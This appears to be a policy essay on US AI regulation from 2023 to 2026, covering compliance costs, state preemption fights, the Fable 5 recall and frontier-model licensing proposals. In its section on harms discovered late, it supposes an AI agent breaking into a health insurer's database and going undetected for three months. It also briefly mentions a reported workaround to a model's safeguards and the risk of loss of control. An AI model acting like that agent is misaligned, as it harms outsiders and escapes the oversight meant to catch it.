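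The automated-decision rules became cheaper mainly because fewer companies have to follow them. The agency limited them to technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement, and now expects them to apply to 10 percent of covered businesses, or 5,233 firms. Rinehart's preferred estimate had assumed that every covered business would have to comply. The narrower scope also means that a person loses the right to opt out if an employee who understands the software reviews its output and can overrule it.

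The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts a typical business's initial cost for the package between $6,058 and $65,312, and its cost after that at $20,431 a year. These figures include the cybersecurity audits, so they cannot be used to check the Claude and Grok estimates of the hours needed for a risk assessment alone.

The agency also claims $282 billion in benefits over ten years, nearly 60 times the cost. This number deserves at least as much suspicion as Rinehart's. It comes entirely from preventing cybercrime, which the audits and risk assessments are supposed to do, and it rose from $186 billion after the agency loosened and delayed the rules. In the impact statement, the agency estimates that a stricter alternative would cost four times as much but bring a smaller benefit, $186 billion. None of the $282 billion comes from the automated-decision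 rules. The agency expects those rules to give people more control and reduce discrimination, but it has not put a value on either.

Evidence from actual compliance will take time. California's risk-assessment duties began in January 2026, but the first filings are not due until April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The filings will show how many assessments each company did but not how many hours they took, so someone will still have to ask the companies for that figure.

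*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates how much of a firm's wage bill goes to following government rules, using data on the jobs at each workplace and the tasks they involve. The average was 1.34 percent between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees, which complicates the usual claim that the smallest firms carry the heaviest burden. The data are too old to cover AI laws, but economists could use the same method to estimate the cost of complying with those laws.

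### Levine and the European comparison

Compliance may be the smaller part of what AI regulation costs. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in June 2025, Joshua Levine argued that states should judge AI laws mainly by their opportunity cost. He includes the short-run expense of administering a rule and the output it displaces, as well as the long-run loss of inventions such as a drug or an early warning system for natural disasters. He is most worried about laws that regulate AI models themselves, because AI is a general-purpose technology and a rule on the model could slow its use in every industry. He wants states to study their existing laws first and to set up regulatory sandboxes, which relax certain rules for companies trying out new products.

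Levine's logic is sound, but his evidence is mostly indirect. He cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and others that AI could add 2 to 10 percent to world output. Those forecasts cover AI as a whole, but a state law puts at risk only the part it prevents or delays. He also reports that dozens of small Colorado companies told their governor they feared the state's new AI law. Their concern deserves serious attention, but it was a prediction made before the law had any effects.

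Levine relies most on the example of Europe. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union (EU), and American start-ups raised 165 percent more venture capital than European ones in 2023. Levine calls Europe's precautionary regulation "a key culprit," and names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its AI Act. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were already very large when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024.

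Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's technology lag has deeper causes than digital regulation. She points to Europe's many languages, scarcer venture capital, differing national laws, bankruptcy rules that are harsher on founders who fail, and a poorer record than America's of attracting talented immigrants. If Bradford is right, repealing the GDPR would leave most of the gap in place, and adopting a similar law would not make America lag as Europe does. The rules could still do harm, even if they are not the main cause of the lag.

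The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that well-designed rules often help innovation because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. A duty to assess the risks of an AI system may not give engineers as definite a target as a pollution limit does.

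Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, takes a position between Levine's and Bradford's. In *Regulating AI*, he puts capital markets and immigration first among the reasons for America's lead, then adds European regulation. He cites a study that found European technology firms attracted less venture investment relative to American ones after the GDPR. This is better evidence than a comparison of market values because it measures what changed when a law took effect. But the study covers only the short run, and it concerns a privacy law, while Furman's claim is about Europe's AI rules.

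Furman proposes six principles for regulating AI, and Levine could accept most of them. Regulators should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks and compare AI with fallible humans instead of with perfection. They should remove existing obstacles, such as slow permits for data centers, and leave oversight to agencies that already know each industry. They should avoid rules that protect incumbents and accept that some problems, such as lost jobs, call for training or wage subsidies instead of rules on AI.

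The first principle requires a regulator to count the harm done by delay, including cancer deaths if new drugs arrive late, alongside the harm done by the technology. The principle does not include estimates of these harms. The estimates Furman cites for AI's effect on productivity growth range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, so the cost of slowing AI by a given proportion could vary tenfold. The calculation is more practical for a single use that people have already tried. Furman cites a study of 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which found a significantly lower crash rate than for human drivers. A regulator can use figures like these to estimate how many crashes a year's delay would cause.

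## Former CGO authors on state laws and frontier models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Koopman left CGO, where he had been executive director, to start the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes policies friendly to new technology. Chilson became its head of AI policy. CGO's profile pages, *Christopher Koopman* and *Neil Chilson*, record the moves. Rinehart was at the American Enterprise Institute, so CGO had lost its main 2023 authors on AI, who continued to make the same argument for other employers.

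The institute began with AI and energy, and formed a partnership with the University of Utah. In the university's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, Koopman says that his staff of 12 speak for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet." This role follows from Thierer's point about opportunity cost, since firms that haven't been founded cannot lobby, though the same is true of the future victims of products that haven't been built.

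### A moratorium on new AI rules

Chilson's 2023 op-ed asked Congress to hold off on AI rules for at least a year. Thierer wanted a statute that would also restrict the states. Soon after Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, the R Street Institute published his plan for a learning-period moratorium, which would suspend new AI-specific rules for a set time while the technology develops. Under it, Congress would bar any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability," and state or local laws that interfere with a national market. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and national security would still apply to AI, and states would keep some traditional fields, such as education and insurance. Meanwhile, federal agencies would review which of their existing rules cover AI.

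The bar on open-ended liability is in some tension with Thierer's book, which relies on lawsuits for much of what licenses would otherwise do. Ordinary negligence claims would presumably survive. But courts have rarely had to decide what an AI developer owes to strangers, and a moratorium could stop legislatures from settling the question.

The precedents for Thierer's plan include the 1998 ban on discriminatory internet taxes, which Congress made permanent in 2016, and a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight. The spaceflight law is the closer match, but it supports his plan less than it appears to. It kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most safety rules for passengers, who must sign a statement that they understand the danger, but the FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. Thierer's plan does not similarly distinguish between volunteers and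 bystanders.

Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, pressed the idea on the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April. In May the committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees* gives the states' objection that Congress had done almost nothing about AI itself and now proposed to stop the states from doing anything either. It adds that the ban probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This is debatable because Congress can displace state law when it regulates commerce. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress must do so by regulating private conduct, and cannot order states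 not to legislate. A ban with no federal rule behind it is therefore at least more open to a constitutional challenge.

Thierer told a House subcommittee that American developers were caught between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so California's rules can affect people in Utah, who don't elect California's legislators. That is a good argument for a single national rule, but not for the budget provision, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a federal one. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

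In September, Thierer (2025) asked another House subcommittee for "a clear national policy framework." On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department then joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

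Congress returned to the subject in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would put much of the California and New York transparency laws into federal law and add an emergency power to shut models down. The bill goes further toward meeting the states' objection because Congress would enact protections of its own.

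### Three years without a pause

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Koopman and Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute who also runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, replied in April with *The problem with pausing data centers*. They argue that advanced AI cannot grow without computing power, so pausing data center construction would also pause AI.

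Koopman and Frazier treat the three years since the 2023 open letter as an experiment. The letter proposed a six-month pause, but developers sped up. "The catastrophe never came," they write. They say models became more reliable because people used them and found the faults, and cite an 80 percent drop in false statements between two generations of OpenAI's models.

The record is evidence against predictions of disaster soon after GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Someone who had put the chance of disaster at 5 percent a year would have given three years without one a probability of about 86 percent (0.95 cubed), so those years should hardly change that person's estimate. The models have also changed, and safe experience with GPT-4's successors is only partial evidence about more capable systems.

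Koopman and Frazier also say that nobody, including the signatories, proposed workable rules to adopt during the pause. This is unfair, because the letter itself called for dedicated regulators, audits, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, and California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models. They have a better point when they ask what institutions would learn from a pause, because institutions learn to handle a technology partly by watching people use it. They don't discuss how data centers affect local electricity prices and water supplies, which gives local voters a reason to object even if they have no views on AI.

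### The recall of Fable 5

Two months later the danger to developers came from the executive branch. In April the AI company Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find serious security flaws in software on a large scale. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested an "FDA for AI," a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before anyone can sell them. The administration backed away from that idea. On 2 June Trump signed an order that, according to The Washington Times (2026), lets companies voluntarily give the government early access to their most cyber-capable models and forbids anyone to read it as a licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes defending government networks.

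Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company shut the models off for every customer to comply. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials acted because they believed they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the workaround a narrow flaw that posed no more risk than models already on the market.

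The freeze lasted 18 days. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on a new evaluation of "diversion risks," the chance that the models would reach the wrong users.

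Chilson and Thierer (2026) responded within two days in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They say they dislike Anthropic's politics, but they defend the company here. They argue that a drug maker at least deals with a known procedure, while Anthropic lost a product that millions were using because of "non-public, unexplained concerns of a few government officials." They expect companies to hold back new models if any flaw might bring a shutdown, and they point out that all software has flaws that need patching. They also suspect that Anthropic may gain in the end, because the government has set a precedent for requiring a license.

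Officials issued the directive after release, in response to a specific problem, and Thierer has always preferred that timing to prior approval. He and Chilson still judge the directive worse than licensing, so they must care about more than timing. A developer also needs to know the standard in advance and hear the reasons for a decision. They end by asking Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" under civilian control, whereas in 2023 Chilson urged Congress to do nothing. They do not say whether officials acting under such a law could stop a release, which is the question on which they and Anthropic disagree.

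### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September, Sanders went further and introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

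Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to its prison terms of up to 20 years, its cabinet department for AI and its pause with no fixed end. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to give the public half of the leading AI companies and to pay for social programs from AI wealth, since a tighter limit on the industry leaves less to share. There is a tension, but a government could consistently want both a slower industry and a larger share of it. Thierer and Thielman also cite a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure measures how much investors would put at risk and is only an indirect measure of what the public would gain.

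The bill's definition is easier to criticize. Leading models already match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and research, so a prosecutor could argue that the first half of the definition covers products on sale today, whether or not they could disempower anybody.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Wildavsky's argument for learning from mistakes holds only if someone notices the mistake, its victims can make the responsible party stop or pay, and society can recover and try again. Thierer concedes the last point by making an exception for catastrophic harm. A frontier model could violate all three conditions. If one helped a terrorist make a virus, the developer could not recall the virus, and most of the people killed would not have been the developer's customers.

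The threat of lawsuits does not solve this, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model that has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the developer can lose only its own $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the profit. Even careful, well-informed managers could therefore decide to release the model.

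Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for prior testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026), published on 10 June, two days before the directive. He accepts much of what Thierer says about regulators. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei thinks the evidence from Mythos Preview has ended that stage. He now wants frontier models to undergo technical tests and audits, as airplanes do, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

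Anthropic's own proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic would support Congress overriding state law only on these subjects, and only with a federal law at least as strong as this proposal.

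The thresholds largely address the fear that licensing would crush start-ups, though a growing company would still face the burden just as it began to challenge the leaders. The comparison with airplanes is weaker. Aviation inspectors know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether developers will lose control of a model, and Anthropic admits that society's defenses against that risk are less developed. Without a clear test, a regulator who can block releases would have to rely on judgment, and Chilson and Thierer could repeat their June complaint about an unpredictable official.

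Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose something milder in *Radical Optionality* (2026), where they answer Thierer by name. They share his doubts about governments' ability to predict technology, and they reject a precautionary rule that would hold AI back until developers prove it safe. But they think permissionless innovation depends on a tacit belief that AI will never become extremely powerful. They argue that hardly anyone would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI acquires comparable military importance, they expect the government to step in, and to do it badly if it is unprepared.

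They therefore want officials to build expertise now and leave most restrictions for later. Developers would report safety results to a federal office, the law would protect employees who warn of serious dangers, and the government would pay for more testing. Winter and Bullock also want an agency to define which models count, because a number fixed in a statute goes out of date. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold.

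They play down the burden of regulation, saying an abandoned federal reporting rule would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months, although the Commerce Department had allowed for up to 5,000 hours of work in total. A skeptic could add that an agency with staff and powers will look for ways to use them. Still, they published their warning about clumsy emergency action in April, before the Fable 5 directive in June. As Just Security points out, the administration had earlier dropped a plan for Commerce to collect developers' safety-test results.

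### A harm discovered late

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a public health insurer's database and did little damage, but the insurer did not discover the break-in for three months.

Koopman and Frazier could fairly say that this would not be a catastrophe, because the insurer would survive the error and could respond to it, as trial and error requires. The case would fit less well with their claim that bad outcomes come from "familiar human failures, not systems escaping human control." The harm would also fall on an outsider. The insurer could not protect itself by switching to another AI company, and for those three months it could not sue, investigate or fix anything.

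A breach like this would only modestly support Amodei's plan, since a test before release might miss the problem. A duty to report incidents promptly would address the delay directly. It would probably cost far less than licensing, and people who rely on remedies after harm occurs have good reason to want it.

### Chilson's reply on catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chilson's review of the book in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, is his fullest answer on extreme risk. He objects that they define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, which builds the danger into the definition. An economist, for example, can understand a market without running it. He argues that language models predict text, while engineers use methods people can inspect to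 design the parts of an agent that set goals and act.

This was a reasonable description of early chatbots with planning software attached, but it no longer describes the leading agents well. Developers now train models by having them practice long tasks and rewarding success. As a result, much of the planning happens inside the model, where engineers have trouble inspecting it.

Chilson's second argument is stronger. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to interventions, and some of their behavior cannot be forecast by any shortcut. An AI that tried to run the world would face the same uncertainty as a human planner, and would meet resistance. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control everything. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one could cause destruction, which takes much less foresight, since someone can release a virus without predicting how the economy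 will respond.

Chilson is also arguing against a claim of near-certainty, and a reader can agree with him entirely and still think the risk is large enough to justify tests. He wants governance for "real risks," including cybersecurity and misuse, which are close to two of the four dangers in Anthropic's proposal.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) attributes part of the result to anger at the administration's support for the AI industry. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and Sherrod Brown took an Ohio Senate seat from an opponent he called "the face of data centers."

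Thierer gave his forecast the next day in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). He expects the new Congress to hold investigations and issue subpoenas, and doubts it will pass a comprehensive AI law. Without one, states would keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, move on to robots, and attach more conditions to data-center permits. He worries most about open-source developers and small companies that build on other firms' models.

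Some people who want stricter rules also want the federal government to set them. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They agree with Thierer that the states should not lead, but they want decisive action, whereas he first asked for a moratorium.
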